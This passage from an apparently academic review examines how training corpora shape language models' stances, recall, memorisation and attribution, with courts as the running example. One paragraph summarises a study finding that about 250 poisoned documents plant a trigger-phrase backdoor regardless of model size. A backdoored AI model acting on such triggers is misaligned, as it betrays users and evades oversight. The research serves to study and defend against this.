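All six datasets lean the same way on every issue, and the models do too, with a few exceptions in Pythia. They lean toward welfare, environmental protection, a liberal society and an open foreign policy, and against free-market economics, budget cuts and limits on migration. The models and most of the datasets have hardly any leaning on law and order. Across the eight issues, Olmo 3's base model correlates at 0.92 with its pretraining data, the fine-tuned version at 0.96 with the fine-tuning data, and the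 DPO version at 0.93 with the DPO data. Falcon2 correlates at 0.88 with RefinedWeb. Pythia gave many invalid answers, and its correlation of 0.66 with the Pile is not statistically significant.

Olmo 3's base model therefore already leaned the same way as the finished model, though its answers were less consistent. Post-training seems to have strengthened this leaning. The stance is clearer in the fine-tuning data than in the pretraining data on five of the eight issues, and clearer in the DPO data on three. This evidence comes from a single family of models, whose midtraining data already include instructions with answers.

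### Whose corpus does a model match?

Each of these correlations is based on eight points. A correlation also doesn't measure whether a model's stances are as strong as its corpus's. If they were half as strong on every issue, the correlation would still be 1. It therefore can't show whether the model learned the actual shares, which is what the training objective rewards.

The resemblance between the corpora is a bigger difficulty. The stances of RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997. If a model correlates at a with one corpus, and the two corpora correlate at b, the model's correlation with the other corpus has to lie within

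ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With a = 0.88 and b = 0.997, Falcon2's correlation with the Pile must be between 0.84 and 0.91, even though Falcon2 was not trained on the Pile. The match shows that Falcon2 resembles English web text in general, but it can't show that the stances came from RefinedWeb. Ceron and colleagues also say that their correlations do not establish a cause.

An audit on legal questions had the same problem. In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025) searched open corpora for documents about 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion and the death penalty, and had a language model score each document's support for the ruling. Two early Olmo models correlated with their training corpus, Dolma, at 0.57 and 0.63. But six of the eight models studied correlated significantly with Dolma, including GPT-4o, whose training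 data are secret.

Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation with post-training data, but Ceron and colleagues found a very strong one. The studies used different models and questions, and a small post-training set may contain few documents on 32 particular cases, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

Xu and colleagues also compared the models with Americans who had answered the same questions in a survey, and found no significant match for most models. So the common view in a corpus is not necessarily the common view among people. Lay judgements of a court's cases could help separate the court's policy from public opinion, but they would miss this difference. A model may have picked up the opinion of people who write a lot about courts, and comparing it with the general public would lead researchers to wrongly rule out common opinion as the source.

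### When a small source leaves no trace

Most institutions' writing makes up only a small part of a training corpus, and a model may learn nothing from it. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, using invented biographies that each gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They mixed the biographies into web text and trained small models on the mixture. Because the facts were random, a model could learn them only from the biographies.

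A model of 70 million parameters, trained on text that included 320,000 biographies, learned almost nothing from them when they made up 10 to 25 per cent of the text. Its accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30 per cent. A model of 410 million parameters, trained with 1.28 million biographies, had near-zero accuracy when they made up 30 per cent of the text, but got 80 per cent of the facts right at 40 per cent. Longer training barely helped. At a share of 20 per cent, the smaller model still could not recall the facts after being trained on each biography about 3,000 times. When the mixture was held constant and the model was made larger, accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain size and then jumped above 60 per cent.

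Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A model can store only so much, and training fills the space with whatever lowers the average penalty most. Suppose a model has room for ten units of information. It learns the most useful patterns in web text first, so the first unit lowers the penalty on web text by 12 points, the second by 6, the third by 4 and the kth by 12/k. The biographies would fill six units, and each unit lowers the penalty on biographies by 10 points, because all the facts are equally frequent and none helps to guess another. Each reduction counts toward the average in proportion to its source's share of the text.

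If the biographies make up 10 per cent of the mixture, a unit used for them saves 0.1 × 10 = 1 point. Even the tenth unit used for web text saves more, 0.9 × 12/10 = 1.08 points, so all ten units go to web text and the model learns no biographies. At 20 per cent, a unit used for biographies saves 2 points. The fourth unit of web text saves 2.4 points but the fifth saves only 1.92, so four units go to web text and six to the biographies, and the model learns all of them. A larger model would learn all the biographies even at 10 per cent. If it had 16 units, ten would go to web text, because an eleventh would save only 0.98 points, and the other six would go to the biographies. More passes over the same mixture change none of these values.

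For a model of size M, Gu and colleagues derive the frequency a single fact needs to be worth storing:

f ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

Here α describes how quickly the penalty on web text falls as models grow. The estimated α predicts an exponent of 1.28, and a separate experiment gave 1.15. With the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer.

No court's decisions could make up 20 or 30 per cent of a model's training data, but here that share was spread over a great many people. At 30 per cent, each of the 320,000 people took up about one token in a million. Learning depends on how often each fact appears, so Gu and colleagues could teach a model more by deleting data. When they kept a random 56 per cent of the 1.28 million biographies and repeated them more often, accuracy on the whole set rose from near zero to 40 per cent. When they kept 62.5 per cent,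 each person came up too rarely and accuracy was near zero again. In a similar experiment with real Wikipedia biographies, adding one-line summaries multiplied the number of facts learned by up to 20. By analogy, a model has a better chance of learning a tribunal's fifty leading cases, which textbooks and later judgments keep summarising, than fifty thousand ordinary ones.

Unlike a list of unrelated facts, a decision policy has a few dozen weights that help predict thousands of rulings, so learning them should improve prediction a lot for the capacity they use. Still, a rule can also fall below the threshold. Gu and colleagues found the same sudden jump when they mixed in exercises on the slope of a line between two random points. They expect more gradual transitions in real sources, where some things are easier to learn than others. Their largest model had 6.9 billion parameters, and by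 their formula the thresholds for today's biggest models should be far lower.

### Number or share?

Whether a model learns one kind of behaviour, a planted response to a trigger phrase, seems to depend on the number of documents that teach it, not their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 documents were enough to plant such a response in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much other text as the smallest.

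This need not contradict the results on biographies. A trigger phrase is rare or absent in the rest of the corpus, so little other text teaches the model a different continuation, and a single association takes up much less of the model's capacity than 1.6 million separate facts. The training text in Souly and colleagues' main experiments also grew in proportion to the model. By Gu and colleagues' formula, the necessary share of the text would fall slightly faster than the text grows, so the necessary number of documents should stay level or decline a little. With the exponent measured on biographies, that number would fall by somewhat more than a third between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. This is a rough extrapolation from facts to a very different behaviour, but it does not predict that larger models need more documents.

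Opinions about long trials resemble the biographies in that they compete with other text on the same question. A tribunal's set phrases and citations are more like a trigger, because they hardly occur anywhere else. A model might learn from a modest number of judgments how this tribunal's cases usually end, yet give the popular answer to a user who never mentions the tribunal. A tester can check for this by presenting the same case with and without the tribunal's name. A small share, such as the 1.64 per cent match rate that Waight and colleagues (2026) report for Chinese state-coordinated media in an open dataset, could therefore be too little for one effect and enough for another.

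### Filters and their taste

Developers change how common each view is in the data before training starts. Most of the web is repetitive or badly written, so they score pages with a classifier and drop those that score low. Someone has to decide what a good page looks like. For GPT-3, in 2020, the standard was Wikipedia, books, and web pages that were popular on the discussion site Reddit. The classifier learned to tell these from random web pages and gave high scores to pages that resembled them.

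Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from US high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas got higher scores. Each of these effects was modest by itself. For example, a doubling of local house prices was associated with a rise of one percentage point. Subject matter had a larger effect. Among opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points above those about food. Accuracy seemed to have no effect, since reliable and unreliable news sites got similar scores.

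Developers have since moved towards asking whether a page is educational, which leaves open who decides that. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports that the classifier for FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection of 1.3 trillion tokens, was trained on ratings by the language model Llama 3. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on exam-style tests, while models trained on DCLM, a rival collection with more conversational text, did better on some tests of common sense. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes scoring pages by their suitability for primary and grade school and keeping the top half, then the top 35 per cent in a later phase. A judgment on pre-trial detention is long, formal and impersonal, so it would probably pass the GPT-3 filter easily, but it might score poorly on suitability for primary school.

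The new standard may also be closer to the old one than its name suggests. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) finds that such classifiers can reward a style like Wikipedia's rather than educational content. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested the common methods for filtering harmful text and found that they remove harmful content but also make groups vulnerable to discrimination appear less often in the data. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that open corpora often misrepresent African American Language in the text they do include, as well as underrepresenting it.

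Filtering seems to have a smaller effect on political balance. Ceron and colleagues compared four pretraining and midtraining sets that had been selected differently. The stances in these sets still correlate at 0.96 on average, although they differ in strength on foreign and economic policy. A better test would classify the political stances of pages from a single pool before and after filtering.

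A filter can affect what a model learns even from pages that pass it. If Gu and colleagues are right, the extra copies that Olmo 3's developers made of their top-rated pages could determine whether a model learns a rare fact.

### Opinions without weights

Even a perfect count of opinions would not reveal a decision policy. Suppose 100 applicants complain about slow trials. Fifty had a long delay, and 25 of those were in prison, as were 25 of the other 50. One court finds a violation whenever the delay was long, and another whenever the applicant was in prison. Each court finds 50 violations, so an auditor who counts only outcomes would see no difference between them, even though they disagree about 50 of the 100 cases. To tell the courts apart, the auditor has to count outcomes separately for long and short delays and for prisoners and free applicants. This requires documents that report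 the facts along with the result, and it amounts to estimating how much weight each court gives each fact.

Counting opinions doesn't reveal the voting procedure either. In the contract case, the totals for each question are the same whichever way the court combines the judges' opinions.

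## Memorised wording and memorised rulings

A model can memorise the result of a case from documents that report it along with the facts. A tester who uses cases the model has read may then mistake this memory for evidence that the model has learned the court's policy.

### The prefix test

Verbatim memorisation means that a model can reproduce a passage of its training text word for word. To test for it, researchers give the model the beginning of the passage (the prefix) and check whether it continues with the original words (the suffix). The prefix and suffix are commonly 50 tokens each, and most studies require an exact match, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026).

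Reproducing a 50-token suffix exactly is a demanding standard. When a model samples each token according to its probability, its chance of producing the whole suffix is the product of the 50 token probabilities. If each is 0.99, the model produces the suffix 61 per cent of the time. At 0.9 each, it does so about once in 200 attempts, although it has clearly learned the suffix well. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) therefore uses log P(s | p), the log-probability of suffix s after prefix p, and compares it with log P(s | c, p), where c is the surrounding context. Most earlier studies tested prefixes without surrounding context.

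Court judgments can also produce false positives, because courts reuse standard wording. A model may complete a standard paragraph on the right to a fair trial without having stored the judgment it came from. Running the same test on judgments published after the training cutoff would show how much the model can complete from standard wording alone.

### What raises memorisation

Models memorise more when they are larger, when a passage occurs more often in the corpus, and when the prompt is longer. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, cite experiments by Carlini and colleagues for all three effects.

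The way developers train a model also affects how much text it memorises. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) compares two models of 3 billion parameters on book excerpts that occurred up to 128 times in their training data. One model learned to continue text from left to right, and the other also learned to fill in a missing middle. The fill-in-the-middle model recited little of what it had seen only a few times, but at 128 copies it recited more passages than the left-to-right model. The developers of Apertus, an open Swiss model, used a "goldfish loss", which leaves some tokens out of the training penalty so that the model never learns a passage in full. *Apertus* (2025) reports no verbatim memorisation in the versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, even after 128 exposures and with prefixes of up to 5,000 tokens.

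Prominence has a similar effect on the recall of single facts. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for the month-end prices of American shares. For 2014 to September 2023, the average error was 3.2 per cent for the largest fifth of companies and 15.2 per cent for the smallest. Small companies' prices fluctuate more, which makes them harder to guess, but the model also got the direction of the monthly change right 80 per cent of the time for the largest companies and 49 per cent for the smallest.

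### Phrases, outcomes and rules

A model that can complete a slogan from state media has memorised its wording. xAI's chatbot Grok was probably also repeating memorised wording when it refused a request by citing the policy of another company, OpenAI. Memorised wording of this kind does not show that a model can apply the policy it names.

A stored outcome is the knowledge of how a particular court decided a particular case. The model may have learned it from many news reports, textbooks and later judgments that share no sentence with the ruling. A prefix test would miss this knowledge, and a goldfish loss may not prevent it. A more direct test is to give the model the case's name and date without the facts and ask for the result.

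Models memorise rulings unevenly. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) found that models made up facts about US Supreme Court cases most often for the oldest and newest cases, and least often for those from 1953 to 1969, so a case's age is a poor guide to whether a model has stored its outcome. A model needs a rule to decide a case that nobody has written about.

### Food and clothing for 110 cultures

Many outputs are not copies of any passage, so a prefix test cannot trace them. Li and colleagues studied this problem using OLMo-7B because they could search its training corpus, Dolma. They gave the model unfinished sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat", and similar ones about clothing. They collected 300 completions for each of 110 cultures, and a second model extracted the foods and garments.

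For each item, they searched the corpus for documents that link it to the culture. They scored a document by

log₂(mentions of this culture / mentions of all other cultures)

with a small constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. A score of zero or more means that the culture gets at least as many mentions as all the others together. Such a document counts as evidence if the culture and the item occur within 2,048 tokens of each other, the longest stretch OLMo-7B reads at once. If the score is between −1 and 0, they must be within two sentences of each other.

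The contribution score is the share of documents mentioning the item that count as evidence for the culture. Li and colleagues compared this score across the cultures for which the model had produced the item, and called the item memorised for any culture that scored at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average. If there were five or fewer cultures, the one with the highest score qualified, provided its score exceeded 1/110.

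An item memorised for one culture can turn up for another, as when the model described a Korean neighbour as wearing a kimono. Li and colleagues call this cross-culture generalisation. They call an association diffuse if the model produced the item for at least half of the cultures, as it did with chicken and jeans. An association is weak if the item is a vaguer term that fits the model's own definition of a memorised item, such as "robe" for kimono, or if it combines diffuse items, such as "black t-shirt".

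| Association | Share of different foods | Share of food responses | Share of different garments | Share of clothing responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised | 46% | 4.1% | 26% | 0.8% |
| Memorised for another culture | included above | 11% | included above | 4% |
| Diffuse | 4% | 79% | 11% | 91% |
| Weak, from a memorised item | 31% | 4.9% | 32% | 3.1% |

Nearly half of the different foods were memorised, but memorised foods made up only about 4 per cent of the responses, because the model repeatedly gave a few common foods. Most of the remaining garments, a third of the total, were variations on diffuse items.

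These associations related to frequency in the corpus in different ways. Cultures mentioned in more documents had more memorised items, with rank correlations of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. The model also gave their items to other cultures more often (0.72 and 0.76). For cultures with fewer food-related documents, the model borrowed more foods from other cultures, but this relationship was almost absent for clothing. The more common a diffuse item was in the corpus, the more cultures the model gave it to, and almost all diffuse garments were at least 1,000 times as frequent as memorised ones. Weak associations had no clear relationship with frequency.

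The United States is an exception. It is among the cultures mentioned most often in the corpus and has many different memorised garments, yet only 3.01 per cent of its clothing responses were memorised and nearly 96 per cent were diffuse. The definitions probably explain part of this. If Americans mostly wear jeans and T-shirts, and the model also names these for many other cultures, the method cannot count them as American, however many American documents mention them. The 3.01 per cent is still about four times the average for clothing.

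The threshold is also flawed because an item that the model produced for exactly six or seven cultures can never reach 2.6, even if every document links it to just one of them. Among n scores, none can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations above the average, which is 2.24 for six cultures and 2.45 for seven. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with a threshold of 2, which removes this problem, and the correlations with frequency barely changed (0.69 for food and 0.57 for clothing).

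People from eight of the cultures also judged which items were typical of their own culture. The method's results matched their judgements fairly well for clothing, with an F1 score of 0.85 (an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect agreement), and less well for food, at 0.67. But even when documents link an item to a culture, the model may not have learned the link from them.

If the same is true of legal knowledge, a model trained on little text about a small tribunal may give a generic answer or apply the rule of a more famous court. A tester who finds that the model does not follow the tribunal could compare the model's cue weights with those of larger courts.

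### Predicting what the model has already read

A model that "predicts" a ruling from 2015 may have memorised it from its training data. Lopez-Lira and colleagues showed how much a model can memorise by asking GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023, for economic figures. They gave it only each figure's name and date.

| Average error | January 1990 to September 2023 | October 2023 to February 2025 |
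|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| GDP growth | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | 0.06 points | 0.48 points |
| Daily close of the S&P 500 share index | 0.61% | 16.87% |

Anyone who tested GPT-4o as a forecaster on these earlier years could mistake this memory for economic judgement. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that the model's answers alone can never show which of the two it is using. The tester wants to know what the model would have answered if its training had stopped before the event. A correct answer from the actual model could come from skill or recall, and a wrong one may come from a model that knows the result but answers as if it did not.

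Telling the model to forget is therefore no solution, and when tested, the instruction had mixed results. GPT-4o was given a system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a user's message, to use no information from after 2010. It correctly judged whether GDP growth exceeded 2.5 per cent in 97.6 per cent of quarters up to 2010 and in 98 per cent of later ones. When the user's message repeated the instruction, the model declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and was right in 69 per cent of the rest. If Lopez-Lira and colleagues' argument is right, even this does not show what a model without the knowledge would have said.

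Studies of legal and monetary decisions face the same difficulty. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) has models predict the answers of US Supreme Court justices and tells them not to use the actual opinion or outcome. Its main comparison is a better safeguard against memorisation than this instruction. It measures how much a profile of the justice's earlier opinions improves the predictions, and a model that remembers the outcome can use it with or without the profile.

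*FedSight AI* (2025) describes a group of AI agents that predict the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, and tests them on 16 meetings. It argues that recall cannot explain the results, because agents that deliberate over current data do better than models relying on what they learned in training. But the data include market estimates of the coming decision, which would help any forecaster. The data may also make it easier to identify the meeting. In tests by Lopez-Lira and colleagues, GPT-4o named the right year 98 per cent of the time when given only a day's front-page headlines from the *Wall Street Journal*.

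Models do not recall every published ruling, though. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), three models decided cases from summaries. The judges had split on these cases, and the models agreed with the courts only 46 to 54 per cent of the time. If they had recalled the rulings, they should have done far better.

What a model has memorised can also affect work that looks clerical. Lopez-Lira and colleagues consider it generally safe to have a model extract names and reported figures from old documents, but not to have it identify risks, because knowing what happened later affects what looks like a risk. Similarly, a model that codes court files could be more likely to call a delay "serious" if it has memorised that the court found a violation. The weight attributed to delay would then partly reflect the outcome. This may have happened in Weller and Barkett's comparison,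 where GPT-5.4-mini coded the cases.

### Cases decided after the cut-off

The most convincing remedy is to test the model on cases decided after its training data end. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) collects forecasts before the official figures come out, so no model can have read the figures. A tester could do the same with pending cases. But the new sample has to be large. Lopez-Lira and colleagues warn against using a few recent cases to check a much larger set of old ones, because so small a sample can easily miss a substantial effect of memory.

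A fall in accuracy after the cut-off still needs a control, since later cases may differ from earlier ones. One control is to compare models with different cut-offs on the same cases, as *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) does with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Ovcharov (2026), in *Multi-Legal-Bench*, made a similar comparison using court decisions from five European countries. All nine models scored lower on 1,099 decisions from 2025 onwards than on 4,908 decisions up to 2023, by 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points. Two of the models had cut-offs in 2023 and 2024, so they could not have been trained on any of the later decisions. They lost 2.4 and 2.1 points, while the much newer Claude Sonnet 5 lost 3.0. Ovcharov concludes that the decisions themselves had probably changed.

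This is weak evidence about remembered outcomes, because most of the tasks involved identifying things like the type of court or document. Only the French part required models to predict the outcome from the facts. The best model got 44 per cent of those cases right, compared with 32 per cent for always choosing the most common outcome, so it can hardly have recalled most of the rulings.

Testing on new cases does not help if their text reveals the result. Judges already know the result when they write their account of the facts, and their wording may hint at it. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) examined this in predictions for the UK Employment Tribunal. A model that used only such wording, which made up 4 per cent of the features, did almost as well as models that used the full text. When the researchers removed this wording from the training data, performance recovered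 to nearly the original level, so the models could also find useful patterns in the claims and facts. A tester can avoid the problem by using documents from before the decision, such as the original claim.

### Masked names and altered facts

When there are too few new cases, testers can disguise old ones. Arvin (2025), in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, gave GPT-4o 5,314 passages from American judgments and asked it to choose, from five options, the legal rule that a cited case stands for. He then had another model replace the case names and citations with invented ones. GPT-4o's F1 score fell only from 0.744 to 0.728, and 88 per cent of its answers stayed the same, so it did not depend much on names. However, the surrounding argument and the five options kept their original wording, so the model could still have recognised the text.

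Masking works badly on long, detailed documents. GPT-4o identified the company in every masked earnings call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft that Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested, and in 31 per cent of calls by small companies. Given a single masked headline about one of the largest companies, it named the right company 7.5 per cent of the time, hardly better than the 7.0 per cent it would have scored by always naming the company with the most headlines.

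A model can recognise a company without recalling what happened to it. When GPT-4o received a month's masked headlines at once, it named the company 29 per cent of the time for months after the model's training cut-off and 21 per cent for months before, so it must have inferred many names from general knowledge. In a test on court cases, the danger is that a model recognises a case from its facts and also recalls the result.

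Testers can also alter a fact that matters, for instance by shortening the nine-year trial to eighteen months, and see whether the model still gives the old result. Scoring the model against the original outcome would be a mistake, and no court has decided the altered case, so the tester needs lawyers' judgements or the weights from the court's past decisions to establish the right answer. Lopez-Lira and colleagues mention a study in which changes to companies' financial statements reduced accuracy to chance. If that study still counted the real outcome as correct, a forecaster that had memorised nothing could have shown the same drop.

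### An invented example

In an invented example, suppose a model agrees with a court on 90 per cent of cases published before the model's training cut-off and 60 per cent of those decided after it. The court finds a violation in half the cases in each set, so giving the same answer every time would score 50 per cent.

The 90 per cent score shows that the model reproduces the court's published results, but not how it does so. The 60 per cent score is the better estimate of how it will do on new cases, but its precision depends on the number of cases tested. With 100 later cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 50 to 70 per cent, so the model may be no better than always giving the same answer. With 1,000 cases, it runs from 57 to 63 per cent. Even then, the ten points above the baseline could come from common opinion or telltale wording. To find out whether the model decides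 as the court does, the tester would have to estimate its cue weights.

Suppose memory explains the whole gap, and the model would correctly decide 60 per cent of the published cases it doesn't remember. If r is the share it remembers correctly, its overall accuracy of 90 per cent on published cases means that r + 0.6(1 − r) = 0.9. Then r is 0.75, so the model must remember three-quarters of the published cases.

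But the court may have changed instead. New judges or a new precedent could have altered the weight it gives to delay, so even a model that had learned the old policy perfectly would do worse on later cases. To check this, the tester can fit a regression to half of the published cases and use it to predict the other half and the later cases. If it gets 75 per cent right in both sets, the court probably still treats the coded facts much as before, and memory becomes the more likely explanation. If its accuracy falls to 50 per cent on the later cases, the court or its caseload has changed, and the model may have learned a policy that the court no longer follows.

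## Tracing a model's behaviour to training documents

A tester cannot tell from a model's answers whether the model learned a court's cue weights from judgments, textbooks or common opinion, so finding the source requires going back to the training corpus. Training data attribution methods score training documents by how much they contributed to something the model does. The tester can then see whether the highest-scoring documents are judgments, textbooks or newspaper columns.

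Here, a document "contributed" to an answer if the model would have been less likely to give that answer without the document in its training data. Testing this directly requires training another model without the document, so most methods estimate the effect or measure something easier instead.

### Four kinds of method

Text search is the method that takes the least compute. BM25, a ranking formula from search engines, scores a document by the words it shares with the query. Rare words count for more, and each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds passages of a model's answer that occur word for word in the training data. Li and colleagues' study of foods and garments also used text search. These methods rely on shared wording between what the model writes and the documents that taught it, so they suit slogans and citations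 better than decision policies. A judgment about a land dispute may teach a model how to weigh delay and still share few words with a question about a criminal trial.

Other methods compare internal representations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a text. Two passages about slow courts can produce similar numbers with few words in common. The tester can take the numbers from the model under study or from a separate model built for search. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) write in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* that such methods rely on the assumption that an example is influential if it lies close to the test case in some space of features. But closeness alone doesn't show whether the model was trained on a document, because a document it never saw could lie just as close.

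Gradient methods estimate how training on a document affected a model's answer. The gradient of a text lists how fast the model's penalty on that text would change with a slight increase in each parameter. Training on a document moves the parameters against its gradient, so if an answer has a similar gradient, the training also made that answer more probable. These methods rely on the assumption that gradients measured at the end of training show what the model would have done if it had never been trained on the document.

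Engineers can test how a document affects a model by leaving it out, training the model again and comparing the two models. Testing each of a million documents this way would take a million training runs, and even two models trained on identical data can differ if they start from different random parameters. Researchers therefore leave out large groups of documents instead, usually to check a method that needs less computation.

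### The influence function

The best-known gradient method is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, derive it in this form:

I(z, q) = (1/n) · ∇L(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here z is a training document, q is the answer the tester wants to trace, and n is the number of training documents. The score estimates how much the penalty on q would rise if engineers removed z and retrained the model. A positive score means that z supported the answer.

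The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. ∇L(z) is the document's gradient, which measures how the penalty on the document changes with each parameter. H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how the average training penalty curves around the final parameters. Removing one document barely moves the parameters in directions where this penalty curves sharply, because the penalty on the other documents would rise quickly, but it moves them much further in directions where the penalty is nearly flat. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, therefore converts the document's gradient into a movement of the parameters. ∇L(q)ᵀ converts that movement into a change in the penalty on the answer. The factor 1/n is each document's weight in the average penalty.

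The derivation reduces the document's weight gradually instead of deleting it at once. It calculates how fast the best parameters change at first and assumes that this rate stays constant until the weight reaches zero.

A one-parameter model shows the error this assumption can introduce. Suppose the training data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the model is one number θ with a penalty of ½(θ − z)² on each data point z. The average penalty is lowest at the mean, so training gives θ = 4. The gradient for the 10 is θ − z = −6, and the second derivative is 1, so H⁻¹ is also 1. The formula predicts that dropping the 10 changes θ by ¼ × 1 × (−6) = −1.5. But the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true change is −2.

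The estimate is too small because, as the weight on the 10 falls to zero, each remaining number's share of the average rises from a quarter to a third. For the mean θ of n numbers, the formula estimates the change from removing a number z as (θ − z)/n, while the true change is (θ − z)/(n − 1). With four data points the estimate is 25 per cent too small, and with a million it is too small by one part in a million. The error is negligible when someone removes one document from a large corpus, but not when they remove a large share of it.

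Language models violate the assumptions more seriously. The derivation assumes training has reached a true minimum, but developers usually stop earlier. In some directions the penalty may be flat or curve downwards, and the inverse then either doesn't exist or is misleading. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the standard fixes change what the formula calculates. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore interpret a score as the trained model's response to slightly more weight on a sentence, rather than as a direct prediction of retraining. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering a language model's data.

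### How K-FAC and TrackStar replace the Hessian

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters. A model with 100 million parameters, which is small today, would need 10,000 trillion entries. No computer can store the Hessian of a large model, let alone invert it.

The crudest solution, GradSim, leaves the Hessian out and compares the gradients directly, as if the penalty curved equally in all directions.

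To approximate the Hessian, K-FAC first replaces it with a related table, the Fisher information matrix, which has no negative curvature, and adds a small constant so that the table can be inverted. It then treats the layers as independent, which leaves one block per layer. Within a layer, the gradient at each token is the product of two much shorter lists, the layer's inputs and the error signal passed back to its outputs during training. K-FAC treats these two as varying independently, so it needs only one small table for each. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, so its full block would have a trillion entries. The two small tables have a million entries each, and their inverses give the inverse of the whole block. A refinement called EK-FAC corrects some of the approximation error with another pass over the data.

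TrackStar first compresses each gradient into a much shorter list by multiplying it by a table of random numbers, which roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are. It then estimates the curvature by recording which entries of the compressed gradients tend to be large together. These gradients come from both the training documents and the test questions, and TrackStar gives less weight to whatever dominates the questions as a group. If every question begins with "Did the state violate", that opening should have less effect on the ranking. Finally, TrackStar compares gradients by cosine similarity, which ignores their size, so a document cannot rank high merely because its gradient is large.

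### Documents that show a procedure

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) provided the first large-scale evidence that a model can learn a procedure from documents about other cases. The researchers studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they used EK-FAC to rank 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on its answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The mathematical questions asked for simple arithmetic, the slope of a line between two points, or the solution of a linear equation.

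A document that influenced one slope question tended to influence other slope questions with different numbers. This correlation appeared in three of the four combinations of model and mathematical task. It was absent for most factual questions, since a page about Mount Everest does not help a model give the opening date of a library. Ruis and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning, to rule out similar wording as the cause. The correlation mostly disappeared.

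They also searched the 500 most influential documents for the answers. For the smaller model, they found the answers to 55 per cent of the factual questions and 7.4 per cent of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30 per cent and zero. The results of individual arithmetic steps did appear elsewhere in the 5 million documents, but ranked lower. Documents that ranked high for the slope questions often contained a formula or code for calculating a slope. At least one such document was in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions for the smaller model and for all 20 for the larger.

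A decision policy is also a procedure for handling different facts. If models can learn to calculate slopes from worked examples with other numbers, they may be able to learn how a court weighs delay from judgments about other people. The correlation also suggests a test, in which a tester could compute training documents' influence scores for the model's answers on twenty published cases about slow trials. The same documents should influence most of the answers if the model applies a general procedure, whereas each answer should have its own influential documents if the model remembers the rulings.

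That "something general" need not be the court's policy. A newspaper column that calls every long trial a disgrace would also influence all twenty cases, so the test can distinguish memory from a general rule without showing whether the rule is the court's or the public's. The mathematical results are also limited, because some of the correlation came from the format of the reasoning steps. Ruis and colleagues used only a sample of the pretraining data and ignored the fine-tuning data, where a developer's rule would be. They did not retrain the two models without the influential documents, but they did check their method on a smaller scale. When they removed examples it had picked out from the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random.

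### Do the highest scores go to the right documents?

Sindlinger and colleagues designed a test of attribution methods in which the right answer is known. They took a property of English, such as the use of reflexive pronouns, and removed the sentences containing it from a corpus. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on the reduced one, then kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The removed sentences made the difference on these questions, so a good attribution method should rank those sentences near the top. The study used GPT-2-type models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

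The success rate was the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that had the property. In the model with the most training data, it reached 86 per cent for sentences like "There are few cars". It was at most 51 per cent for the word order of certain questions and for words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation, and 30 per cent for reflexive pronouns. For facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, the best method reached 35 per cent in that model and 26 per cent in one trained on Wikipedia. K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar did best on facts. GradSim was consistently the weakest.

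BM25, a text-search method, scored 100 per cent on reflexive pronouns and matched the best gradient method on question word order, but did worse on the rest. Its perfect score probably reflects the design of the questions. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by how much more each supported "The boy hurt himself" than "The boy hurt herself", and BM25 can use the one word that differs.

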